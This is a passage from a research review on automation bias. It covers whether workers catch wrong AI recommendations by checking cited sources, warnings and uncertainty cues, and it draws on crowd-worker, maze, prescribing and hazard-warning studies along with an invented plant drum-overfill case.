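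Reading a document takes time, so a plant might prefer an assistant that explains how the document supports its advice. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches with 80 crowd workers who judged whether claims were true. Some read passages found by a search engine, and others read a language model's explanation. Those who read explanations were faster than those who read passages and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong.

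Si and colleagues then had the model argue both for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than they did with the search engine. Showing explanations and search results together was no better than showing search results alone, so adding a good source to a persuasive explanation may not undo the explanation's effect.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a similar comparison with 162 US adults from Prolific. Each participant marked 15 table entries as correct or incorrect. An AI had supposedly extracted these entries, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the entries were plausible false versions the researchers had created.

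One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model. Participants in the third group believed that a different AI had checked the answer and would explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually instructed the model to justify the answer, though its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong answers.

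Irons and colleagues report the share of answers that people accepted and the share that they judged correctly. With 30% of answers wrong, these two figures give an estimate of overreliance:

overreliance = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60

For the whole article, this is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 26%. A similar calculation gives underreliance.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
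|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| All answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which would falsely reassure an employer who looked at nothing else. The group with AI explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as either of the other groups, but it also accepted almost every correct one, which offset those errors. If the AI had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, this group would have scored better on overall accuracy while missing the same share of the AI's errors.

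Showing people only three paragraphs from the sources saved time without an obvious loss in error detection, but they rejected more of the correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers that the extracts were too short to confirm. This seemed to happen more with answers that combined several facts. A diagnosis usually combines several facts too, so an operator who sees three short extracts from a manual might reject good advice for the same reason.

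People who read the sources in this experiment caught about three-quarters or more of the wrong answers, far more than the 37% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But the tasks were very different. Each article contained the facts needed to judge the answers, the participants' only job was to find errors, and errors were common. The researchers also left out work by participants who did not open the material.

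### Experiments that require reading

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have required workers in a high-stakes job to read an AI's sources and then measured how many wrong recommendations they caught. This is a large gap in the evidence, because requiring operators to read the source before acting is an obvious policy for a plant to consider.

A proper test would randomly assign some workers to a version that makes them read the source and others to a version that leaves it optional. The study by Irons and colleagues is the closest substitute because they kept only the articles for which participants had opened the supporting material, and replaced anyone who skipped it too often. The results therefore describe people who opened the sources, and do not show what happens when an employer forces reluctant people to open them.

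In the *U-Lens* (2026) study, participants had to spend five "verification credits" checking parts of an AI's answer before they could submit their work. Both interfaces in the study had this requirement, so comparing them cannot show whether it helped.

Making sources easy to open may achieve much of what a rule requiring people to open them would. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 crowd workers to consider eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that opened with a click in the same window. Reading the documents was optional, but 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only three opened none. By contrast, 15% of participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened at least one source every time they could.

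The two studies differed in time and task as well as in how easily participants could reach the evidence. The crowd workers had up to five minutes per claim, and their task was explicitly fact-checking. They also opened more documents when the AI explained less, possibly because a fluent explanation makes the source seem unnecessary. In the group that saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw an explanation.

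The crowd workers still used the AI's verdict in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 73.4% of the cases where it was right. The 35.7% is not directly comparable with the other overreliance rates, because the alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which carried no penalty. In a plant, doing more research may leave an alarm unresolved. The study also gave every group evidence, so it does not show how many errors the documents helped people catch.

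A warning in the answer might also lead people to check the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a pilot study in which six participants checked the citation 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not. After checking, they adopted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was irrelevant.

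The number of participants is not the only reason to be cautious about these figures. Half the answers were correct whether the cited source matched or was irrelevant, so some people who rejected an answer because its source was irrelevant probably rejected a correct one. The published averages also imply that people who did not check the sources adopted nearly all the answers with irrelevant sources but only about 60% of those with matching ones. Without checking, they could not tell the two apart, so chance or the method of averaging must have distorted some of the results.

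Professionals may not check sources even when they are expected to. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 researchers who review papers for journals or conferences said they did not thoroughly check the references. The sample is small and the question was about scholarly references, but the situation is similar when a plant procedure tells operators to consult the manual and no one records whether they did.

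### Four steps to catching an error

The probability that a worker catches wrong advice by reading the source is

P(caught) = P(source opened) × P(source contradicts the advice) × P(contradiction noticed) × P(worker acts on it).

Each probability after the first applies only to cases that have passed the earlier steps. For example, the third is the probability that a worker who has opened a source containing a contradiction notices it. The formula leaves out errors that the worker catches in other ways, such as by looking at a gauge.

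The next table uses invented values for a plant. In the first row, operators open a quarter of the sources, close to the rate for Theta, and 40% of the sources contradict the wrong advice.

| Situation | Opened | Contradicts | Noticed | Acts | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional reading | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 5.6% |
| Optional reading, better sources | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 11.2% |
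| Required reading | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 21.3% |
| Required reading, done carelessly | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 10.6% |
| Required reading, better sources | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 42.6% |

The chance of catching an error is the product of the chances of success at each step, so it can be low even when each chance is fairly good. In the last row, no step fails more than 30% of the time, yet operators miss more than half of the errors. Requiring operators to read the sources nearly quadruples the share of errors they catch in the first row. About two-thirds of that improvement disappears if people who have to open every source read half as attentively, and nobody has measured how much their attention would fall.

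The results for Theta give a rough check on the last three steps combined. If participants who opened the sources would otherwise have been right 19.5% of the time, opening them led participants to correct 17.5 of every 80.5 errors, or about 22%. The invented values in the first row give almost the same figure (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 22.4%). This agreement is partly luck, and the estimate assumes that participants who opened the sources would otherwise have done no better or worse than the others.

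People can miss a contradiction even when the evidence is in front of them. Some of the AutoCAMS participants opened the decisive reading without taking it in, and the same can happen with text. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. When a manual contradicts a diagnosis, the conflict would usually be less obvious than one between figures in the same paragraph.

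To act on a contradiction, Theta's users only had to choose the other answer. An operator may have to stop a unit, call a supervisor at night or explain a loss of production. Even if reading the source were required, a worker who expects blame for an unnecessary shutdown could see the problem and still follow the advice.

In the drum case, the second step fails because the cited section contains nothing about this particular transmitter, so even an operator who reads it carefully will find nothing that contradicts the diagnosis. The section could help indirectly if it described how to confirm drift, such as by comparing the transmitter with an independent gauge, because the operator would then have a reason to check the instrument that shows the level rising.

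## What makes a recommendation easy or hard to check

When workers check the advice of a good aid, they usually find nothing wrong, so a worker who skips some checks may be acting sensibly rather than carelessly. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, what the check can reveal, how much harm the error would do and how long the check takes. A citation can make the check quicker, but that doesn't help if the cited document lacks the fact that would expose the error.

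### When a check pays

In a simple model, a worker gains from a check when

q × d × L > c,

where q is the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that the check reveals the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the check. When the check consists of reading a cited source, d is the probability that the source contradicts the wrong advice and the worker notices. The model assumes that the worker then acts on it.

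In an invented example, a packing line stops and an AI assistant diagnoses a dirty sensor. It recommends cleaning the sensor and restarting. Such diagnoses are wrong 5% of the time, and restarting after a wrong one causes 60 minutes of downtime. Measuring the motor current takes 4 minutes and reveals 80% of wrong diagnoses. Checking every time would therefore save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes of downtime per stoppage, which is less than the 4 minutes the check takes.

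| Change to the example | Expected saving per check | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 min | 4 min | No |
| The check takes half as long | 2.4 min | 2 min | Yes |
| Every wrong diagnosis causes an accident that closes the line for 30 days | 1,728 min | 4 min | Yes |
| One wrong diagnosis in 1,000 causes such an accident | 4.1 min | 4 min | Just |
| As in the row above, but the aid is wrong only 1% of the time | 0.8 min | 4 min | No |

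In the last row, the possible accident is as bad as before, but the better aid makes the check seem not worth the time. A plant would not value an injury in minutes of downtime, and with a higher value for L the check would be worth doing again. However, the worker spends 4 minutes on every check and may never see the accident.

Workers also have to estimate the AI's error rate, q, from experience. After 100 correct diagnoses in a row, a worker might reasonably estimate it at about 1%. That estimate could be far too low for rare, dangerous faults, even if it is right for routine ones.

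*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that researchers should judge reliance by what people could have expected, not by how the advice turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's advice is appropriate even when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this "strategy-graded" reliance. By this standard, some acceptances that count as overreliance when judged by outcome were reasonable decisions.

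The standard still allows selective checking. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. Operators could similarly check recommendations only for unusual faults.

The model leaves out two things that matter in a plant. First, the worker who makes the check usually loses time or misses a production target, while much of the loss from an accident falls on colleagues and the company. Skipping the check can therefore benefit the worker even when it is bad for the plant. Second, a check can lead a worker to reject good advice, as seems to have happened when Irons and colleagues showed people only short extracts from a source.

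### Mazes with four exits

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a cost-benefit account of this kind in five experiments with 731 people from Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right about 80% of the time. The easy mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50.

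Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's supposed path to it, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with no path shown | Increased |
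| A highlighted path, on easy or medium mazes | No clear change |
| A highlighted path, on hard mazes | Decreased |
| A written path instead of a highlighted one, on medium or hard mazes | Increased |
| A highlighted path that turned blue after crossing a wall, on hard mazes | Fell to 0% |
| A bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each correct answer, on hard mazes | Decreased |

These results fit the model well. The highlight saved people little time on an easy maze, where they could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check a path, but a lot on a hard one. The written path contained the same information but took more effort to use, and overreliance was no lower than when people saw no path. The larger bonus raised the value of catching an error.

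People may not have weighed costs and benefits as the model describes, though. A path that turns blue at a wall makes the error hard to miss, even for someone who has not decided to check. Only 15 people saw that version, so the 0% does not show that nobody would accept such an error.

The direction of these effects probably carries over to a plant better than their size does. In the maze, the path fully proved the answer, and anyone could see whether it crossed a wall. When an assistant misdiagnoses a pump, its explanation may contain no obvious error, and the worker needs technical knowledge to see what is wrong.

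### Why some advice is harder to verify

Fok and Weld generalise from cases like the maze. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that accurately describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. They compiled 29 experimental results on explanations. In five of these, the explanation allowed verification, and people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, it did not allow verification, and none gave clear evidence of such an improvement. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and five results are few, so the pattern supports their theory but doesn't prove it.

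The same kind of explanation can be conclusive for one question and useless for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

The variation on the maze closest to fault diagnosis is one where all the exits are reachable and the task is to find the nearest. A valid path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, and Fok and Weld expect people to need the shortest path to every exit to check the answer. A diagnosis similarly claims that one fault explains the readings better than the alternatives do, but a citation about that fault doesn't provide the comparison.

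Verification complexity measures how much work a check takes. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, describe it as the number of steps in which a person acquires, transforms, interprets or uses information to find out whether a system is right. They credit the concept to Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, who rated the tasks in 40 studies, six of them from healthcare. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in single tasks, typically those that involved diagnosis and were complex to verify, although human-factors researchers had mostly held that it occurs only when people have several tasks at once. But few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the link with complexity is only an association.

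Later experiments have given mixed results. In AutoCAMS, participants checked somewhat less as diagnoses took more steps to verify, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that a more complex task did not lead to more automation-bias errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses how 120 senior medical students in that experiment used drug references. They prescribed three or eight medicines to imaginary patients, while software warned them, correctly or incorrectly, of dangerous prescriptions. They could check each medicine in a standard handbook built into the system.

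The students were about equally likely to open the reference that mattered in both versions. Those who opened any references spent 33.6% of their time reading them when there were three medicines and 19.5% when there were eight. The typical task took 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, so they read for roughly a minute in both cases. If operators behave the same way, they may spend little more time reading when an assistant cites eight documents than when it cites three.

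Easy access to a conclusive source did not solve the problem either. The researchers made sure the handbook entries were clear and told students to believe the handbook if it disagreed with the software. Of the students who opened the entry contradicting a false warning, 45.9% still acted on the warning. Students who made these errors spent a smaller share of their time reading. In the model's terms, d was well below 1 even though the source contained the answer. Students who missed an error also reported a lower mental load than those who caught it, which does not fit well with the view that people fail to check because the task overloads them.

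*Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people who find a task difficult may rely more on an aid, but that the aid may also make more obvious mistakes on difficult cases, which leads them to trust it less. In a plant, the increased reliance is more worrying when the aid's mistakes are hard to see.

### How a citation can fail

A citation in a plant can fail in at least five ways, and each needs a different check. The examples below are variations on the drum case, in which the assistant cites the maintenance manual's section on transmitter drift.

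| Failure | Example | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The manual has no such section | Open the link |
| The source is real but does not support the claim | The section is about cleaning the transmitter | Read the passage |
| The revision is out of date | The plant has since changed the calibration range | Compare the revision with the plant's list of current documents |
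| The equipment model is wrong | The section describes a similar transmitter from another series | Compare the model number with the nameplate |
| The passage is correct but the diagnosis is wrong | The transmitter works and the outlet valve has stuck | Look at the second gauge and the outlet flow |

An operator can find out in seconds that a cited section doesn't exist, and can tell that a section is irrelevant by reading it. In the other three failures the cited passage looks correct, so the operator needs information that it doesn't contain. An old revision may differ from the current one by a single number, and manuals for related models often share most of their wording.

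Software can find some bad citations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built an assistant that searched 162 documents about climate storytelling and answered with quotations. A separate program compared each quotation with the documents. It gave 84 of the 1,340 quotations a medium or low score, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 79 of these were faulty. The assistant had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6.

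The 79 faulty quotations are 5.9% of the total, but the true share could be higher because the researchers did not review the other 1,256. The comparison also tested only whether the words appeared in the documents, so an exact quotation would have received a high score even if it did not support the assistant's claim.

In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), doctors checked 159 links between AI-written summaries and ten medical notes. Twelve links (7.5%) were wrong, and another 18 (11.3%) joined phrases with slightly different meanings. For example, one summary said "sore throat and cough" where the note named a condition that often, but not always, causes them. This task is closer to technical work, but the model searched only one short note at a time. A plant assistant has to choose among many manuals and revisions, so neither percentage is a safe estimate of its error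 rate. A plant could estimate its own rate by having engineers check a random sample of citations. If 12 of 200 were faulty, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 10%.

AI output on process safety can also be wrong in ways that a citation check would miss. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an evaluation of four leading language models on hazard and operability studies, in which engineers work through how a process might depart from its design. Only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. The evaluation did not assess citations or live operation, but a scenario can be invalid for a particular plant even if every document it draws on is real.

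### The rule and the state of the plant

An industrial recommendation usually combines a general rule about equipment or procedure with a claim about the current state of the plant. A manual can confirm the rule, such as how to recalibrate a transmitter or how tightly to fasten a bolt. Confirming the plant's current state, such as whether a valve has stuck, requires instruments or an inspection.

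A citation can settle a question that only requires looking up a rule. If a technician asks for the tightening torque of a flange, for example, a citation to the current manual for the right model is enough. A recommendation about a fault is harder to check because the worker also needs to know which rule applies.

The advice in the drum case contains at least five claims.

| Claim | Kind | What could confirm it | Result |
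|---|---|---|---|
| This type of transmitter can drift and read too high | Rule | Maintenance manual | True |
| Recalibration corrects the drift | Rule | Maintenance manual | True |
| Operators may bypass the alarm in the meantime | Rule | The site's alarm procedure | Not cited |
| This transmitter has drifted | State | Second gauge | False |
| The drum is not filling | State | Second gauge and flow meters | False |

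The citation supports the first two claims, which nobody would dispute. The decision to bypass the alarm depends on the other three.

The operator could test the diagnosis with a short calculation, shown here with invented flows. Suppose 30 cubic metres of liquid enter the drum each hour and the same amount normally leaves. The outlet flow has dropped to a third, or 10 cubic metres an hour, so the drum gains 20 cubic metres an hour. If each metre of the drum's height holds 2 cubic metres, the level rises by a metre every 6 minutes.

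The second gauge is rising and the outlet flow has fallen, as they would with a stuck valve. If the transmitter had merely drifted, the gauge would be steady and the flow would be normal, or higher than normal if the level controller had responded to the false reading by opening the valve. The actual readings rule out drift as the explanation, but they don't prove that the valve has stuck, because a blockage further down the pipe would look the same. Someone may have to go and check which it is, but the operator already knows enough not to bypass the alarm.

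In the cost-benefit model, stopping too soon matters more than the order of the checks. Suppose the advice has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an overflow would mean 10,000 minutes of lost production. Reading the cited section takes 5 minutes and has perhaps a 2% chance of exposing an error, so it saves 10 minutes on average. Looking at the gauge takes a few seconds and has a 95% chance of exposing it, so it saves 475 minutes. Both checks are worthwhile, but an operator who is satisfied by an accurate citation and skips the gauge misses nearly all the benefit.

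Giving the assistant more documents would not close this gap. Siddique argues that retrieval-augmented generation cannot supply most of the operating experience and understanding of context that AI systems lack, because people acquire these by making predictions and seeing what happens. His paper is largely theoretical and concerns safety analysis, but the point about the drum does not depend on his theory, since no manual contains tonight's outlet flow. An assistant connected to live readings could report the flow, but it could also misread or ignore the readings, so the operator would still need to see them directly.

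### Quotations, phrase-level links and highlighting

Several designs try to make citations quicker to check by taking the reader to the exact relevant words. Kambhamettu and colleagues built one that shows an AI summary beside its source. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlights the corresponding passage in the source. A phrase with no basis in the source either has no link or leads to a related passage that may contradict it.

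Twenty people, many of them from a hospital's patient advisory group, used it to answer questions about medical notes. Each person had the links for only half the questions.

| Summary | Correct answers without links | Correct answers with links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained errors made by the AI | 12.5% | 70% |
| Approved by doctors | 75% | 90% (not statistically significant) |

The first row shows the largest improvement from any citation design described here, from 5 correct answers in 40 to 28 in 40. With so few answers, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote questions that readers could answer only by resolving a disagreement between the summary and the note, a typical note had just 300 words, and every note contained the correct answer. The design should help a technician check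 an AI summary of a shift log or a procedure, but it would help much less with a diagnosis that depends on the state of the plant.

To make the links reliable, doctors spent 10 to 25 minutes validating each summary and its links, which would be too slow for answers to live alarms.

In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), language models highlighted the key facts in a question and used matching colours wherever their answer relied on those facts. People took an average of 47 seconds to check answers with highlights, compared with 62 seconds without them, and were better at recognising correct answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to persuade people that it was right.

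The results probably differ because the highlights let people compare different things. In the medical notes, a link put an AI statement next to the text that could refute it. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the coloured facts only showed that the answer had used information from the question, and an answer's reasoning can be bad even if it uses every fact correctly. In a control room, an assistant might highlight an accurate high level reading and the correct date of the last calibration to support the wrong diagnosis.

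Xu and colleagues tested two versions of an assistant with 26 professionals who work on climate-related films, journalism, games and other stories. Both versions had numbered citations. One also underlined quotations in green, yellow or red according to how closely they matched the source, and a click took the user to the exact passage. That version also included a map of the documents, but few people used it.

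Trust was higher with the colours (5.11 on a seven-point scale) than without them (4.58). Participants also hovered over citations about six times as often, but this overstates the difference because quotations in the plain version did not respond to hovering. Total hovers over the numbered citations fell from about 90 to 30. Participants opened an average of 2.6 sources each, up from 1.8, but this increase could be due to chance.

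The colours directed attention sensibly, since participants who hovered over both well-matched and poorly matched quotations did so more often, per quotation, for the poorly matched ones. The researchers did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

The risk for a plant is that an operator could easily take a green underline as approval of the diagnosis. The program would mark the passage on transmitter drift green because it is quoted accurately from a real manual. A label such as "quotation matches the manual" would be more accurate than a colour alone. Showing the second gauge and the outlet flow beside the quotation would help more, because it would make it easier to do the check most likely to expose the error. None of these three designs linked an answer to live instrument readings.

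## Showing safety warnings and sources before the recommendation

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the answer came first and the links followed. A plant's AI assistant could instead show a warning, then sources such as readings and manual passages, then the recommendation. None of the studies described here tested that full sequence on industrial workers or anyone else, but there is evidence on some of its parts. People read more hazard warnings when the warnings are part of the instructions. A general warning about AI errors led people to look at more information, but they did not make better choices.

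| What comes first | Example in the drum case | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about the hazard | An overfilled drum can send liquid into the gas line | Whether to take a precaution |
| A warning about the AI | The assistant's diagnosis may be wrong | Whether to check the advice |
| The evidence | The second gauge is rising and the outlet flow has dropped | Whether to accept the advice |

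A worker can obey a hazard warning and still accept a wrong diagnosis, for instance by putting on the right gloves to repair a pump that isn't broken. Evidence that workers obey hazard warnings therefore doesn't show that warnings reduce automation bias.

### Where hazard warnings go

Writers of industrial procedures have long put warnings before the step they concern. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) required warnings (about dangers to people) and cautions (about damage to equipment) to appear immediately before the step and on the same page. Precautions for the whole procedure went in a section near the front. The department has since replaced the guide with standards from the Procedure Professionals Association. Contra Costa Health's *Procedures* (2024), which covers hazardous-materials sites in a Californian county, has the same placement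 rule.

The U.S. Department of Energy justified its attention to warnings by citing an industry study that attributed a quarter of human-performance events to a failure to provide proper warnings and cautions. This supports including warnings, but it doesn't show where they work best.

Laboratory experiments give some support for showing safety warnings early. In a chemistry task that Wogalter and colleagues ran in 1987, people were more likely to obey a warning to wear a mask and gloves when it came before the instructions than after them.

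J. Paul Frantz, then a doctoral student in engineering, found that putting a warning first is not enough if it is in a separate section. In the experiment, which Pobojewski describes in *Product warning labels*, Frantz asked 80 undergraduates to unclog a sink with a drain cleaner and apply a sealant to a wooden plant stand, and he varied the labels on both products. The students believed he was studying the effects of background music, and a hidden camera recorded what they did.

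| Change to the label | Result |
|---|---|
| Moving information from the warning section into the directions for use | The share of people who read it rose from 48% to 82% |
| Naming the exact precaution ("open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated area") | Compliance more than doubled |
| Both changes | Compliance was six times as high as with the original label |
| Numbering the directions | No significant effect |

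Frantz concluded that people scan a label for what helps them finish the job and ignore the rest. A sixfold rise may still leave most people unprotected (for example, a rise from 5% would reach only 30%), and students using drain cleaner are in a very different situation from operators with a written procedure. But the explanation fits a control room well. An operator who wants to know what to do about an alarm could easily skip a warning box at the top of the answer and go straight to the recommendation.

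HPOG's *Best Practice in Procedure Formatting* (2021), a guide for the oil and gas industry, recommends leaving safety statements unnumbered and setting them apart from the action steps. This is compatible with Frantz's findings if each statement stands directly before its step, but not if writers put the warnings in a separate block, which Frantz found people skipped.

A third option is to write the precaution as a condition. HPOG tells writers to always put a qualifying condition before the action, and Contra Costa Health gives similar advice. An assistant in the drum case could write "If the second gauge is steady, bypass the alarm" instead of recommending the bypass and adding a caution. The operator could then miss the check only by skipping part of the instruction itself. Contra Costa Health also wants procedures to specify when operators may bypass shutdown systems or interlocks, and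 suggests that sites define or restrict vague words such as "check" and "verify". "Read the second gauge" is better than "verify the level" for the same reason that "open a window" worked better than a phrase about ventilation.

### Conspicuous warnings in industrial procedures

Making a warning more conspicuous did not help in two experiments by S. Camille Peres and her colleagues at Texas A&M University, reported in *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures* (2021). They tested hazard statements in procedures, which name a danger and tell the worker how to avoid it. They compared how often participants took the precaution with different designs, in a laboratory and in a realistic simulation. The participants included industrial workers.

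People were less likely to take the precaution when the statement carried an alert icon, such as a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark. This was the only consistent effect across both experiments. Putting a box around the statement or highlighting it did not improve compliance.

Vital Record's *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements* quotes Peres as saying that the team designed the first study only to test its method, and decided to collect more data when the result surprised them. She says they have since found the same effect in other studies and that other researchers need to repeat the work. The reason for the effect is unknown. Workers may have learned that text beside a triangle rarely contains new information, but the experiments did not test this.

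Peres, Thomas and Tharpe, in *Symbol Designs And Signal Words*, varied whether the symbol showed the hazard, the consequence or the precaution, and this also had no effect on whether participants took the precaution. In a second study, they asked workers what "caution" and "warning" meant, and few gave the correct definitions. An assistant that labelled its answers with these words would probably not convey the intended difference in severity.

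Chemical Processing's *Study Evaluates Effectiveness Of Warning Symbols* describes a feasibility study in which trainees followed one-page procedures in a virtual warehouse. Compliance varied between procedures, which is a reason not to judge a warning design on a single task.

These studies concern the danger of the job itself and included no AI advice, so they cannot show whether an icon beside "this answer may be wrong" would also backfire. However, they show that a plant should not assume a design works just because it is easy to see.

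### Warnings that appear every time

Habituation, the gradual loss of response to something that keeps appearing, could be a serious problem for a fixed disclaimer. An operator who works 200 shifts a year and consults an assistant 20 times a shift would see the same disclaimer 4,000 times a year. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, 3,800 of those disclaimers would appear with correct advice.

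McGrath (2011), in *The Role of Equipment Warning Labels in the Industrial Workplace*, studied what people remember from a permanent warning. He surveyed 36 students who built stage sets in a university workshop and had used its table saw in the previous three months. The saw had several manufacturer's labels. Twenty-three students (64%) said they had noticed a label, 12 (33%) said they had read one, and 5 (14%) could recall anything specific it said. All five remembered the danger of cutting off their fingers.

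This is only indirect evidence of habituation. McGrath asked the students once, at the end of the semester, so their attention may have been low from the start. Fourteen of them used the saw no more than once every two weeks. Students who had worked there for more than one semester remembered the labels better than newcomers did, the opposite of what we would expect from simple habituation. He also measured memory instead of behaviour, and someone who has forgotten the label may still keep their fingers away from the blade.

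Safety professionals worry about credibility as well as attention. *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), an opinion article in Occupational Health & Safety, argues that frequent warnings about unlikely hazards make people stop believing warnings in general, and that users suspect some warnings exist only because a company fears being sued. A disclaimer under every AI answer may raise the same suspicion, especially if the worker has never seen the assistant make a mistake.

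### Telling people that the AI may be wrong

Participants in the AutoCAMS experiments followed wrong diagnoses despite a prior warning. Everyone with an aid received that warning, so its effect is unknown. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared people who had received such a warning with people who had not, using a task in which they chose job applicants.

The 93 participants sat in a university computer room and imagined that they worked in human resources. About 90% were full-time students, mostly of psychology. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover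 the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

Before the task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three instructions:

- Control: a description of the dashboard and nothing else.
- Error warning: the same description, an explanation that an AI had produced the ratings, and a warning that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential.
- Responsibility notice: the description, a statement that data-protection law obliged them to check and that the decision was theirs, and notice that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

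| Average result | Control | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Interview transcripts opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

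Participants who received the error warning opened a significantly larger number of detailed pages for the first job. For the second job, the warning significantly increased only their use of the interview transcripts, in which applicants had answered a chatbot's questions about their personality. The transcripts contained none of the planted errors, so this extra checking could not find them. A general instruction to check leaves people to guess where the mistakes are.

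The warning did not significantly change the number of correct choices, but the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Judging from the published spread of results, the true effect on the first job could be anywhere from about 0.1 fewer correct choices to about 0.7 more. All the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

Kupfer and colleagues did not score choices separately for wrong and right advice, so their results do not show the warning's effect on overreliance or underreliance. A warning might lead a participant to reject one applicant whom the dashboard had overrated and another whom it had rightly rated highly, leaving the number of correct choices unchanged.

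People who received the warning rated their own decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs, although they had not chosen better applicants. Two of the four statements used for this rating were about considering all the information and accepting the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so the higher rating may partly reflect the extra checking. Still, a plant manager who asked operators how well they were deciding could wrongly take their answers as proof that the warning had worked.

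The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or on decisions. Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. This experiment gives no reason to think that telling operators they remain responsible for every action makes them check more. However, the participants had little at stake, whereas an operator could lose their job.

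Across all the groups, participants who opened more of the applicants' pages made better choices, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49. This does not prove that checking helped, because more careful people may both check more and choose better. But it does make it more puzzling that the warning did not improve choices. The simplest explanation is that the increase in useful checking was too small to have a detectable effect with about 30 people per group.

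### Uncertainty about a particular answer

A disclaimer under every answer doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, and neither does a citation attached to every answer. A statement of uncertainty can help identify wrong answers if it appears more often with them than with correct ones.

Suppose the assistant expresses uncertainty about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If 50 of its 1,000 answers were wrong, it would express uncertainty about 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

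| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant expresses uncertainty | 125 | 30 | 24% |
| Assistant expresses none | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |

If operators checked only the 125 uncertain answers and caught 80% of the errors among them, they would find 24 of the 50 errors. If they checked 125 randomly chosen answers instead, they would find about 5.

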